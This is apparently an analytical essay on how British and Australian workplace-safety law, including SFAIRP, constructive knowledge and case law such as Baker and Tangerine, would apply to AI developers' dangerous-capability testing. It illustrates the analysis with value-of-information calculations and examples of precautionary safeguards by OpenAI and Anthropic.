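In *Johnson v Warburtons* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company did not have to carry out a risk assessment of the steps inside its delivery lorry. A man had slipped on the steps and broken his ankle, and he lost his claim for damages. According to Mondaq's *Johnson v Warburtons Limited, Court of Appeal, 2014*, the company had run 760 such lorries over 20 years without anyone falling from the steps, and no driver had complained about them. The need to take care was also obvious.

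The company won because it already had good evidence that the risk was small, not because of the expense, since an assessment of two steps would have cost very little. If the fleet stayed the same size, that evidence amounted to about 15,000 lorry-years of use. By contrast, a developer would have to get most of its evidence about a new model by testing.

An employer's risk assessment can be insufficient even if it covers every risk the employer noticed. In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), the trial judge had accepted the company's training because it dealt with the risks the company had actually foreseen. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that employers must base training on the risks they *ought* to foresee, according to Brightmine's *Employers must base training on risks they ought to foresee*.

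Failing to assess a risk properly is a separate offence from failing to control it. After the attack on Glasgow Airport in 2007, Luton Airport moved its drop-off zone away from the terminal, so passengers had to cross an access road. In May 2009 a lorry killed Mary Whiting, aged 79, on one of the new crossings. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015) records that the airport's operator was convicted under section 3 and, on a separate count, under regulation 3 for inadequately assessing the risks to people it did not employ. Its total fine of £75,000 also covered its failure to comply with an improvement notice, so the fine does not show how seriously the judge took the inadequate assessment.

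The missing qualification also affects the burden of proof. Section 40 puts that burden on the defendant only for duties qualified by practicability, so under regulation 3 the prosecution would probably have to prove that the assessment was not suitable and sufficient. However, an employer charged under regulation 3 cannot argue gross disproportion.

### Testing and research by designers and manufacturers

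Section 6 of the 1974 Act applies to "articles for use at work". Pinsent Masons' *product regulations protecting workers* (2018) explains that these are machinery, equipment or appliances designed for people to use at work, and their components. Whether software can be such an article is a separate question.

Under section 6(1), anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its design and construction make it safe to use, clean and maintain. They must also carry out, or arrange, whatever testing and examination "may be necessary" to perform that duty. SFAIRP qualifies the duty to make the article safe, and so qualifies the testing only indirectly. A test that could not lead to any reasonably practicable improvement in safety seems unnecessary.

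Section 6(10) narrows that exception by requiring a court to take account of the information and advice that came with an article when it decides whether the article is safe enough. A test might therefore be necessary even if its only result would be a better warning.

Section 6(2) goes further, but it applies only to designers and manufacturers. They must carry out or arrange "necessary research" aimed at "the discovery and, so far as is reasonably practicable, the elimination or minimisation" of risks. This wording has not changed since 1974.

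In section 6(2), "so far as is reasonably practicable" comes after "discovery and", so it is naturally read as limiting the duty to eliminate or minimise risks but not the duty to discover them. Section 6(1)(d) supports this reading. It requires suppliers to take "such steps as are necessary" to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that customers receive new information about serious risks. Parliament's use of both expressions suggests that "necessary" does not already mean "reasonably practicable". This is only moderate evidence, because Parliament rewrote section 6(1) after 1974 but did not change these words in section 6(2).

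A manufacturer could reply that research is "necessary" only if it helps to remove risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Research that could never lead to a reasonably practicable improvement would then be unnecessary, and SFAIRP would indirectly limit discovery. This is a respectable argument, but it makes the word "discovery" almost redundant. Section 6(2) lists discovery as an aim in its own right, and a manufacturer that discovers a danger it cannot reasonably remove can still warn its customers or withdraw the product.

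Suppose a company makes an industrial press and could run a year-long fatigue test for £400,000. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the test would reveal a fault, and values the injuries it could then prevent at £200,000. The expected benefit is £2,000, or £20,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. If SFAIRP limits the duty to look for risks, the company can skip the test. On the natural reading, SFAIRP does not limit that duty, so the company would have to argue that the test was not "necessary", and section 6 does not specify how much weight cost should have in that argument. A court might well still let the company skip the test, but the company could not rely on the ratio of cost to benefit alone.

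Even on the natural reading, section 6(2) does not require endless research. The research must be "with a view to" discovery, so a manufacturer that searches properly and finds nothing has not broken the duty merely because a fault appears later. Other parts of the section set further limits:

- Designers and manufacturers do not have to repeat other people's tests or research if it is reasonable to rely on the results.
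- The duties extend only to matters within the person's control.
- A risk does not count if it would arise only in circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The first of these would matter to AI developers because they sometimes use independent evaluators. If section 6 applied, a developer could rely on an evaluator's results only so far as that was reasonable. It would probably not be reasonable to rely on a test of an earlier model, or on a test done without the tools that users would have.

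If a customer promises in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe, section 6(8) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* relieves the supplier of the design duty as far as is reasonable. The testing in section 6(1) serves that duty, so the supplier may also have less testing to do. Section 6(8) does not mention the research duty, so a customer's promise apparently does not excuse a manufacturer from looking for the risks.

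Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, on which most of its states and territories base their law, resembles section 6(1) more than section 6(2). Sections 22 and 23 require designers and manufacturers, respectively, of plant, substances and structures to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that these are without risks to health and safety. They must also carry out any calculations, analysis, testing or examination that may be necessary to perform that duty. Neither section imposes a separate duty to do research to discover risks, so an Australian manufacturer has a better argument that SFAIRP limits its testing indirectly. However, section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" partly by what the duty holder ought to know.

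### Possible dangers and risks that are not obvious

The general duties in sections 2 and 3 do not mention testing or research, but courts have interpreted them in ways that make it legally risky for an employer not to look for hazards.

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), an inspection of two cooling towers on a museum building found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld their conviction because a possibility of danger was enough. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that requiring proof of actual danger would have caused a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

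The prosecution therefore did not have to prove that the bacteria had reached anybody. A prosecutor in an AI case could similarly rely on a known dangerous capability without proving that anyone had misused it. But the bacteria were actually in the towers, so the decision helps less where nobody knows whether the hazard exists, which is usually the case before a capability test.

The prosecution must prove a real risk, as opposed to a "fanciful or hypothetical" one, according to Estates Gazette. The Court of Appeal allowed a headmaster's appeal on that basis in *R v Porter* (2008). He had been convicted after a three-year-old pupil jumped from some playground steps and later died. An expert with 30 years' experience had found nothing wrong with the steps.

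*R v Tangerine Confectionery* and *Veolia* (2011) dealt with risks between these extremes. Tangerine's employee died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine. In Veolia's case, an agency worker was picking litter beside a dual carriageway when a lorry hit the van behind him and pushed it into him. Tangerine argued that it could not have foreseen that its employee would enter the machine without isolating it, and Veolia blamed bad driving. The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals, leaving fines of £300,000 and £225,000 in place.

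Lord Justice Hughes accepted that foreseeability matters both to whether a material risk exists and to what is reasonably practicable. If nobody could foresee a danger, it is hard to see how anyone could take steps to avoid it. But the employer has to foresee only the general kind of injury, such as a worker being trapped in a machine, not the exact sequence of events. Veal notes in *Controlled risks* that Hughes added that sections 2 and 3 in effect require employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

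McManus and Balysz (2011), in *Sweet tangerine*, thought that the role given to foreseeability technically softened the law for defendants, but doubted that it would make much practical difference. They were probably right, because few industrial injuries are of a kind nobody could have imagined. Veal, whose firm represented parties in the two cases, made a similar point.

For an AI developer, much would depend on how generally a court described the danger. Many people can foresee that a capable model might help somebody break into a computer system, even if nobody can predict the method. On Hughes's approach, a developer could hardly call the danger unforeseeable merely because its tests had not found that method. However, thinking deliberately about a danger takes very little effort compared with months of elicitation, and neither company in *Tangerine* was asking to be excused from an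 expensive search.

### Where cost could limit a search

Section 3 itself is the clearest basis for using gross disproportion to limit an investigation. If a test might protect the public, the developer can try to show, as with any other precaution, that it was not reasonably practicable. On HSE's view of the law, this means showing that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk the test would have averted. SFAIRP would then apply directly to the test, even though section 3 does not mention testing.

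The employer would still have to make a suitable and sufficient assessment under regulation 3. The two duties would usually require the same tests, since a court is unlikely to call an assessment insufficient for leaving out a very expensive test with almost no chance of finding anything.

They could lead to different outcomes for a developer that had done hardly any testing and cited its low risk estimate as a reason to stop. Under regulation 3, the prosecution could reply that the estimate was worthless. An assessment has to be good enough to identify the measures the law requires, and a developer that has only asked its model a few plain questions does not yet know what those measures are.

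## What ought a duty holder to know?

Courts judge a duty holder by what it actually knew and by what a reasonable person in its position would have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A company therefore cannot reduce its duty by ignoring what others have published. The test is harder to apply when nobody has looked for a hazard, as is often true of a new AI model, because a court must then decide how hard the company itself should have looked.

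### The five matters in section 18

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", but section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act defines it as what a duty holder can reasonably do, or could reasonably have done at a particular time, after weighing all relevant matters. The current text is in the *Model WHS Bill* (2025) from Safe Work Australia, a national policy agency. The model binds nobody until a parliament enacts it.

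Section 18 lists five matters. The table applies them to an invented warehouse where cleaners have started using a strong solvent in a closed storeroom.

| Matter | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| How likely the hazard or risk is to occur | Two cleaners breathe the fumes every day |
| How much harm it might do | The fumes can permanently damage the lungs |
| What the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and how to control it | The manager never read the supplier's warning, but a reasonable manager would have |
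| Whether controls are available and suitable | Shops sell an extractor fan that would work in the room |
| What the controls cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | The fan costs $3,000 |

The manager's failure to read the warning is no excuse, and the warehouse almost certainly has to buy the fan.

*How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable* (2013), Safe Work Australia's guide for businesses, treats a control as available if it is on the open market or somebody could make it, and as suitable if it works, is practical in the circumstances, and does not create new and higher risks. Where death or serious injury is at least moderately likely, the agency doubts that cost could ever excuse a business from using an available and suitable control. It says a business that cannot afford a control the law requires should give up the activity.

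The agency that gives this advice does not enforce the law. The model law may also change, because ministers have asked for a review of it, according to Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025).

### What changes when cost comes last

Section 18 does not fix an order for the first four matters, but a duty holder may consider cost only "after assessing" the extent of the risk and the available ways of reducing it. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith described a single comparison of risk and sacrifice. He also expected the owner to make it before any accident, so the two approaches differ partly in emphasis. But under section 18, the National Coal Board would have had no basis for its argument about cost, because it had not considered the particular roadway.

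The order also affects the role of gross disproportion. For Asquith it was the whole test, but in section 18 it is one aspect of cost, which is one of five matters. Read literally, the section might let a court excuse a duty holder from taking a precaution whose cost was high but not grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safe Work Australia discourages that reading and describes "a clear presumption in favour of safety ahead of cost".

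For capability testing, the most important difference may be that section 18 mentions only the cost of eliminating or minimising a risk, not the cost of finding out about one. A developer could reply that testing is itself a way of minimising risk, or that the cost of investigating a risk affects what anyone "ought reasonably" to know about it. Both arguments are plausible, but the second makes cost part of a judgement about reasonable inquiry, and section 18 does not mention gross disproportion in connection with that judgement.

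### Proving what somebody should have known

The standard is objective. According to Safe Work Australia, a duty holder ought to know what a reasonable person in the same position, such as somebody in the same industry, would know. It calls this the "state of knowledge". A prosecutor or claimant can prove the state of knowledge with several kinds of evidence.

Government guidance is often the simplest evidence of what a duty holder ought to know, because it is public and has a date. According to Solicitors Journal, employers without special knowledge are liable from 1963 for hearing loss caused by noise of 90 decibels or more. The Ministry of Labour published *Noise and the Worker* that year, and employers could no longer reasonably claim that they had not been warned. Australian courts may likewise treat an official code of practice as evidence of what people know about a hazard and its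 controls, as Safe Work Australia (2016) notes in one such code.

The agency also expects businesses to consult technical standards, industry publications, scientific literature and their own workers. It does not say how much of the literature a business must read. A single paper in a specialist journal is weaker evidence of what a reasonable business would know than a standard the whole trade uses.

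A supplier's warning can give a business actual knowledge of a danger, which the business can then hardly deny. Under section 23 of the model Act, manufacturers must pass on the results of the tests the Act requires, along with any conditions for safe use. But a manufacturer that has tested very little has few results to pass on, so its customers may remain ignorant too.

An accident record can help either side. The bakery company in *Johnson v Warburtons* relied on 20 years without a fall from its lorry steps, and earlier falls would have counted against it.

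Expert evidence can also help the defence. In *R v Porter*, an expert had found nothing wrong with the playground steps, so it would have been hard to argue that the headmaster, who won his appeal, ought to have noticed a danger. Experts matter less when the danger is obvious, as in *Tangerine*, where the company only had to foresee that somebody might get trapped in its machine.

### A falling plate and a cheap precaution

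After an accident, an expert witness can usually think of something that would have prevented it. In *Slivak v Lurgi (Australia) Pty Ltd* (2001), a civil claim under an older South Australian Act, the High Court of Australia held that such evidence was not enough to establish a breach of duty.

In 1993 Zdenko Slivak was helping to build a 25-metre filter tower for a steel company. He and a workmate were levering a one-tonne steel plate into position, about 15 metres up, when it slipped and they fell with it. Slivak broke both legs. His employer had built the supporting frame out of square, but the law barred him from suing his employer, so he sued Lurgi, which had designed the tower.

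Slivak's engineer said that diagonal struts costing about $2,000 in total would have prevented the accident. A plate within the permitted tolerances might overlap its support by only 1 millimetre on one side. But the engineer agreed that the plate could not have fallen if the builders had followed the drawings, and that a designer could reasonably expect them to do so.

The High Court dismissed Slivak's appeal. Three of the judges, in a joint judgment, limited the designer's duty to matters "within the power of the designer to perform or check", such as the loads on the structure and where it would stand. The Act put separate duties on the builder, so the designer did not have to anticipate the builder's mistakes.

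The same Act required designers of machinery to allow for "reasonably foreseeable forms of misuse", but those words do not appear in its provision on structures. Whether an AI developer had to guard against misuse would similarly depend on how a statute divided responsibility between developers and users. Responsibility for finding out what the model can do is easier to assign to the developer, since it has the model and can check.

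Justice Gaudron dissented and would have sent the case back to the lower court. She thought that evidence of a cheap, simple and effective precaution might oblige the designer to produce evidence that it was not reasonably practicable. Summarising earlier cases, including *Edwards*, she balanced the risk against the sacrifice, as Asquith had, but did not mention gross disproportion. She also said that courts judge what is reasonably practicable by what people knew at the relevant time. Her being in the minority does little to weaken this summary, which rests on older decisions.

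### A death on a chicken farm

Knowing about a danger, even an obvious one, does not settle what a duty holder must do about it. In *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), the risk was obvious, and the parties disputed before the High Court of Australia how closely the company had to supervise its contractors.

Baiada, a chicken processor, hired one contractor to catch and load chickens at a farm in Victoria and another to drive them to its plant. One night in December 2005, an unlicensed worker was moving crates with a forklift when a stack fell and killed Mario Azzopardi, the lorry driver. A jury convicted Baiada of failing to provide a safe working environment so far as was reasonably practicable, and the court fined it $100,000, according to the High Court of Australia's *Appellant's Chronology*.

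Victoria has its own Act, which lists the same five matters in the same order but does not mention gross disproportion or require cost to be considered after the assessment. The state's Court of Appeal agreed that the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but a majority upheld the conviction because the danger was obvious, the precautions were well known in the industry, and safety instructions would have cost very little.

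The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. Four of its five judges said in a joint judgment that showing that a step was possible and might have made the work safer does not prove a breach. The appeal judges had not considered how Baiada would check that its contractors followed instructions, what the checking would cost, or how likely an accident was. A jury might still have convicted Baiada on the evidence, but the trial jury had not had the chance to decide the question properly.

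This reasoning helps an Australian defendant more than a British one because the burden of proof differs. The Australian prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that further steps were reasonably practicable, whereas under section 40 of the 1974 Act a British employer must prove that they were not. In a similar dispute over a capability test that a developer had not run, uncertainty about the test's cost and value would tend to favour the developer in Australia and the prosecution in Britain.

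### Keeping up with new knowledge

The leading British statement on developing knowledge comes from a negligence case, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Mineral oil soaked a factory worker's clothes every day for years, and he died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew about the risk but had neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations.

Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow a recognised practice that has been followed for a long time without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep "reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take greater precautions than average.

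The UK Supreme Court applied these ideas in *Baker* to noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. A government code of 1972 had recommended a limit of 90, and the majority held that an ordinary employer could rely on it until 1988. By then a consultation document had made employers generally aware of a European proposal for a lower limit. The court allowed employers two more years, until 1 January 1990, to introduce protection. The Court of Appeal had allowed only six to nine months.

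Two companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. They were allowed the same two years to act, so they were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985. Mrs Baker's employer had only average knowledge, and her exposure to this noise ended in 1989, so she lost. If she had worked in the same noise at Pretty Polly, she could have claimed for damage done after 1984.

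The two dissenting judges thought that the code and other material available by 1976 should have alerted every employer to the danger, and that ear protection would not have been unduly expensive. Solicitors Journal counted five judges out of nine, over the three stages of the case, who would have found for Mrs Baker. Experienced judges who looked at the same history disagreed by more than a decade about when a careful employer should have known of the danger, even though constructive knowledge is supposed to be objective.

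### Does the duty depend on how hard one looks?

Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. The first asks its model some plain questions, finds nothing dangerous and releases it to the public. The second fine-tunes its model, discovers that it can plan attacks on computer systems, and restricts access. If the duty depended only on what a developer actually knew, the first would have the lighter duty because it had tested less.

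If a reasonable developer would have fine-tuned the model, a court could find that a developer that did not do so had constructive knowledge of what fine-tuning would have shown. The developer would then gain no advantage from not knowing. But if only the developer has the model, nobody else can publish findings about it, so the court would have to decide how much searching was reasonable. That depends on how dangerous the model seemed before the search.

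This is less circular than it looks, because some evidence of danger does not depend on how hard the developer tested this particular model. That evidence includes what the previous model could do, what competitors' models can do, how much more computation went into training, and who will have access. If the previous model could nearly plan such an attack, the developer has good reason to examine the next one carefully, however it answers a few plain questions.

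This settles when the developer should start looking, but not how much looking is enough. Two careful developers could draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as the judges in *Baker* did.

A whole industry can also remain ignorant. If no developer searches thoroughly, they all have few findings to read, and each can point to what the others do. Under *Stokes*, developers can rely on common practice only until newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad, so somebody has to produce that knowledge. Academic researchers and government testers can do so if they have access to the models.

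If a developer keeps a copy of its model, an expert could later run the test that the developer left out, which was not possible in *Edwards* because the wall had already fallen. The result would be good evidence of what a reasonable search would have found, provided the expert used only methods available before the release.

### A developer that never fine-tunes

No Australian or British decision discussed here concerns an AI model, so the next two examples apply those decisions by analogy. In the first, a developer tests its models only with prompts and tools, although published work, including the papers cited in *Confirmation bias*, shows that fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that such tests miss.

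The developer could not sensibly claim ignorance of the method. It ought to know that its tests may understate what the model can do. Knowing this is different from knowing that the model has a dangerous ability, but it is a reason to investigate before relying on a low score.

Fine-tuning would be available, since the developer has the model and the equipment to train it. Its suitability is more debatable, because the extra training may teach the model something new and may produce a more dangerous version that the developer has to keep secure. These are reasons to design the test carefully and protect the resulting model, but they would rarely justify never trying fine-tuning.

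The last question would be cost. The developer would need to estimate the cost of fine-tuning this model on the relevant tasks, and could still win if that cost was grossly disproportionate to a risk it had properly assessed. If it argued instead that its competitors did not fine-tune either, it would have some protection under *Stokes*, but less as the published evidence grew. It might also ask for time to adopt the method, as the employers in *Baker* did, though two years would be generous for a company that already trains models.

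### A method that nobody had invented

In the second case, a developer uses every established method, finds no dangerous abilities and releases its model. A year later, researchers invent a technique that reveals one. By analogy with Gaudron's point about knowledge at the relevant time, the developer did not break its duty by failing to use the technique before it existed. Safe Work Australia takes the same view of controls that become available only after an accident. Similarly, the employer in *Adsett* was not liable for the time before anyone had thought of its extractor.

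Once the technique is public, a developer that still offers the model would have to consider testing it again. Safe Work Australia treats the duties as continuing, and expects a business to review its controls when somebody discovers a new hazard or invents a new way to reduce a risk. A developer that had released the model for anyone to download could still run the test, but might be able to do very little about a bad result.

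The developer might also have foreseen that somebody would invent a better technique. This has happened often enough, as *The Elicitation Game* reports, that a reasonable developer would know a clean test result might not last, even if it could not guess how the next technique would work. This is another reason to keep safeguards that do not depend on the result.

If the developer had invented the technique itself and kept it private, it would be in the position of Pretty Polly. It would know more than its competitors and might have to act years before they did. That gives it a reason not to do the research. Publishing the technique would reduce this disadvantage, because competitors would soon have reason to know about it too, but might also show attackers how to bring out the same abilities.

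## How can the value of one more test be weighed against its cost?

A developer can value a test by working out how much better its decisions would be, on average, if it knew the result. A test averts harm only if some result would change what the developer does. Greater danger therefore does not always justify more testing. If the possible harm is so great that strong safeguards are right whatever the test finds, the developer should install them and may have no reason to run the test.

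### Perfect and imperfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that anyone should pay to learn the truth before making a decision. Suppose somebody must choose an option *a*, and its total cost L(a, s), including any harm, depends on an unknown fact *s*. Then

EVPI = min over a of E[L(a, s)] − E[min over a of L(a, s)]

where E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected cost of the best option for somebody who does not know *s*. The second is the expected cost for somebody who always learns *s* first and then picks the best option.

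Real tests leave some uncertainty, so they are usually worth less. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) replaces the truth with a test result *z*:

EVSI = min over a of E[L(a, s)] − E over z of {min over a of E[L(a, s) | z]}

The second term is the cost of the best option after each possible result, averaged according to how likely each result is. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), first published in 1961, helped popularize this kind of calculation by applying the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling.

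In a 1966 article, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard imagined a clairvoyant selling perfect information to a company bidding for a contract. If his figures are in millions of pounds, the company's own cost could be anything up to £1 million and its rivals' lowest bid anything up to £2 million. Knowing its own cost in advance would be worth only about £10,000 to the company, but knowing the rivals' lowest bid would be worth about £281,000. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide, but the company can do much more with that information, because it can bid just below the rivals' figure or stay out.

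Howard treated the most a company should pay a clairvoyant as an upper limit on the value of any real investigation. The company in his example should therefore not pay accountants £15,000 to estimate its costs, however good they are.

The information also has to arrive before the decision. In the MIT lecture *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, de Neufville describes a test as a stage that engineers can insert before a major commitment. Letting anyone download an AI model is such a commitment, because nobody can recall the copies.

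### A one per cent chance of a dangerous capability

In this invented example, a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it would cause £1 billion of harm with standard safeguards and £100 million with strong ones. Strong safeguards cost £20 million.

Without any test, standard safeguards have an expected cost of £10 million, from a 1 per cent chance of £1 billion of harm. Strong safeguards have an expected cost of £21 million, because the developer pays £20 million and still faces a 1 per cent chance of £100 million of harm. On a plain comparison, the developer should choose standard safeguards.

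A developer that knew whether the model had the capability would buy strong safeguards only if it did. Its expected cost would be 1 per cent of £120 million, or £1.2 million. The EVPI is therefore £8.8 million, and no amount of testing can be worth more than that.

Each round of testing costs £8 million and never raises a false alarm. The first round finds 60 per cent of such capabilities, so it has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding one in this model. If it does, the developer switches to strong safeguards, which saves £880 million by cutting the cost from £1 billion to £120 million. The round is worth 0.6 per cent of that saving, or £5.28 million. If it finds nothing, the chance of the capability falls to about 0.4 per cent and standard safeguards are still the right choice, so that result adds no value.

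Each later round finds half of the capabilities that earlier rounds would have missed. The table gives the value of each round if all the earlier ones found nothing:

| Round | Chance of the capability before the round | Value | Value × 3 | Value × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | £5.28m | £15.8m | £52.8m |
| 2 | 0.40% | £1.77m | £5.3m | £17.7m |
| 3 | 0.20% | £0.89m | £2.7m | £8.9m |
| 4 | 0.10% | £0.44m | £1.3m | £4.4m |

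At a disproportion factor of 1, the developer does not have to run any rounds, because even the first is worth less than £8 million. At a factor of 3 it must run one, and at a factor of 10 it must run three. HSE applies its factor only to the harm averted, not the cost of the safeguards, but doing the same here would change these values only slightly and would not change the number of rounds.

The developer has to compare the value each round adds with the cost of that round. Lecture notes from Linköping University instead subtract the cost of a whole sample from its EVSI, and limit the sample to sizes where the difference is not negative. This gives a maximum sample size, which may be far above the best size. At a factor of 10, ten rounds would together be worth about £88 million and cost about £80 million, so they would pass that check even though the tenth round adds almost no value.

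### Applying the same factor to the safeguards

The calculation so far assumes the developer chooses its safeguards by comparing costs and benefits directly, and applies the disproportion factor only to the tests. This is inconsistent, because strong safeguards are also a precaution. Before any test, they cost £20 million and avert £9 million of expected harm, so their cost is 2.2 times their benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3 or 10, the developer would have to adopt them.

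After one clean round of testing, strong safeguards would avert only £3.6 million of expected harm. They cost about 5.5 times that, so the developer no longer has to adopt them at a disproportion factor of 3. At a factor of 10, it needs two clean rounds before it can leave them out, and must then run a third because that round is still worth more than £8 million.

A developer that wants to release with standard safeguards therefore needs the same number of rounds as before. But it can now also comply by installing strong safeguards at once and skipping the tests. At a factor of 3, one round for £8 million is much cheaper than the strong safeguards. At a factor of 10, three rounds cost nearly £24 million, so the strong safeguards are cheaper. They also leave less expected harm, £1 million compared with £1.9 million after a policy of three rounds.

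### When the harm is ten times greater

If both harms were ten times larger, the capability would cause £10 billion of harm with standard safeguards and £1 billion with strong ones. Before any test, standard safeguards would have an expected cost of £100 million and strong safeguards £30 million. After a clean first round, the figures would be about £40 million and £24 million. Strong safeguards are the better choice before the round and after either result, so the first round is worth nothing, even though the model is ten times more dangerous than in the earlier example.

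Averaged over all possible results, two rounds together are worth £1.84 million, because standard safeguards become slightly cheaper after two clean rounds. In Howard's bidding example, too, knowing both the company's cost and the rivals' bid is worth more than the sum of their separate values. A developer that looked only one round ahead could therefore reject a longer programme that was worth running. In this case, though, the developer would be right to reject any longer programme, because no number of rounds is worth its price.

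The £1.84 million benefit also comes from sometimes saving the £20 million cost of strong safeguards, in exchange for which the developer accepts more expected harm. A duty to reduce risk gives no reason to require a test whose only use is to show that a precaution is unnecessary, and a disproportion factor should not multiply that saving.

### An ALARP calculation for weld inspection

Engineers have already used this method to decide when to stop testing an AI system, though one much simpler than a language model. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained software to find defects in X-ray images of welds and tested it on 246 images. A company could rely on the software alone, pay an inspector £350 an image to check every image, or send the inspector only the most worrying ones. The researchers assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, to set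 a hard standard for the software.

Further testing was worth most for a defect called lack of penetration, even though the software had recognised it in all 60 test images that showed it. Under the statistical assumptions used, there was still roughly a 1 in 64 chance that the software would pass such a weld as sound. Because a missed defect can be so expensive, relying on the software cost an average of £4,502 for each of these images, including repairs and failures, compared with £3,350 for using the inspector.

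Di Francesco and colleagues calculated that perfect knowledge of the software's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 such images. All of this value comes from the chance that the company could do without the inspector. If the software never missed the defect, the company would pay only for the £3,000 repair and save the £350 fee. This would not make any weld safer, because the inspector already finds every defect. For sound welds, more testing was worth nothing because it was not expected to change the company's choice.

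They put the ALARP point where the cost of further testing exceeds its benefit, a disproportion factor of 1. HSE insists on gross disproportion, although three of the five authors give it as an affiliation. The choice of factor matters little for the welds, where the benefit is a saved fee, but it would matter for a test that could reveal an unknown danger.

### When safeguards can replace testing

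In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, with the safeguards it reserves for models of "High" biological and chemical capability. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

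According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. An OpenAI staff member said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence.

This resembles the example with the larger harms. If OpenAI would have used the same safeguards whether or not it could prove the model had crossed the threshold, a long study to settle the point would have done little to protect the public. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a practice other developers could copy.

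OpenAI nevertheless kept testing, which a value-of-information calculation can explain. Outside experts checked whether the model could help design new biological threats, which might have put it at the still higher "Critical" level, and rated none of its attempts Critical. In cybersecurity, the company judged the model below High, so its choice of safeguards there depended on the tests. It also warned that its results were only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

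Safeguards can therefore replace a test only if they would be the right choice after every plausible test result. Suppose the developer in the example with the larger harms could also avoid all the harm by withholding the model, at a cost of £300 million. If a test found the capability, withholding the model would cost £720 million less than releasing it with strong safeguards, which would cost £1,020 million. The first round of testing would now be worth 0.6 per cent of that difference, or £4.3 million. At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to run it even with strong safeguards already in place.

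The calculation assumes that the safeguards reduce the harm by nine tenths, and a developer needs some evidence for that figure. A developer that installs them may therefore shift some testing from the model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards themselves.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. This standard adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model by sophisticated criminals or other non-state attackers. Anthropic had not yet determined that the model needed ASL-3, but its policy at the time required it unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the relevant threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the safeguards because it expected such a model soon.

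Under such a rule, a developer that stops testing early has to pay for the safeguards and cannot use its own ignorance to justify weaker ones. It also has a financial reason to test, since a convincing clean result would save it that cost. This incentive may also tempt the developer to search badly, so somebody independent should check how well it searched.

Anthropic called its decision to treat a model as if it had reached ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how such a model differs from one that has reached ASL-3. The safeguards are the same for now, but if the decision is provisional, later tests could justify removing them. Those tests could save money, but they would avert further harm only if they might also show that the model needed stronger safeguards.

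### A developer that would release anyway

If a developer has decided to release its model with standard safeguards whatever the tests show, no result would change its behaviour. The formula then gives every test a value of zero, so this reckless developer would have a weaker duty to test than one that would act on the results.

The calculation should assume that the developer would obey the law, so it is a mistake to use the developer's actual intentions. An SFAIRP duty would also govern what the developer does with the result. If a test found the capability in the original example, strong safeguards would avert £900 million of harm for £20 million, and the developer could not justify leaving them out under any plausible disproportion factor. The first round is therefore worth £5.28 million again. It would be odd for the value of a test to depend on the duty holder's intentions when constructive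 knowledge does not.

In practice, though, such a company might still ignore a bad result. A regulator could extend the pre-registration that Carro and colleagues propose by asking the company to write down in advance what it will do after each possible result. If the answer is always "release with standard safeguards", the regulator learns before the first test that no result would change the company's plan.

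### Guessed probabilities

The 1 per cent in the example is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. The table gives the value of the first round for other probabilities, using the original harms and a plain comparison of costs and benefits:

| Chance of the capability | Best safeguards before testing | Value of the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Standard | £0.53m |
| 1% | Standard | £5.28m |
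| 2% | Standard | £10.56m |
| 3% | Strong | £8.84m |
| 5% | Strong | £1.40m |
| 10% | Strong | £0 |

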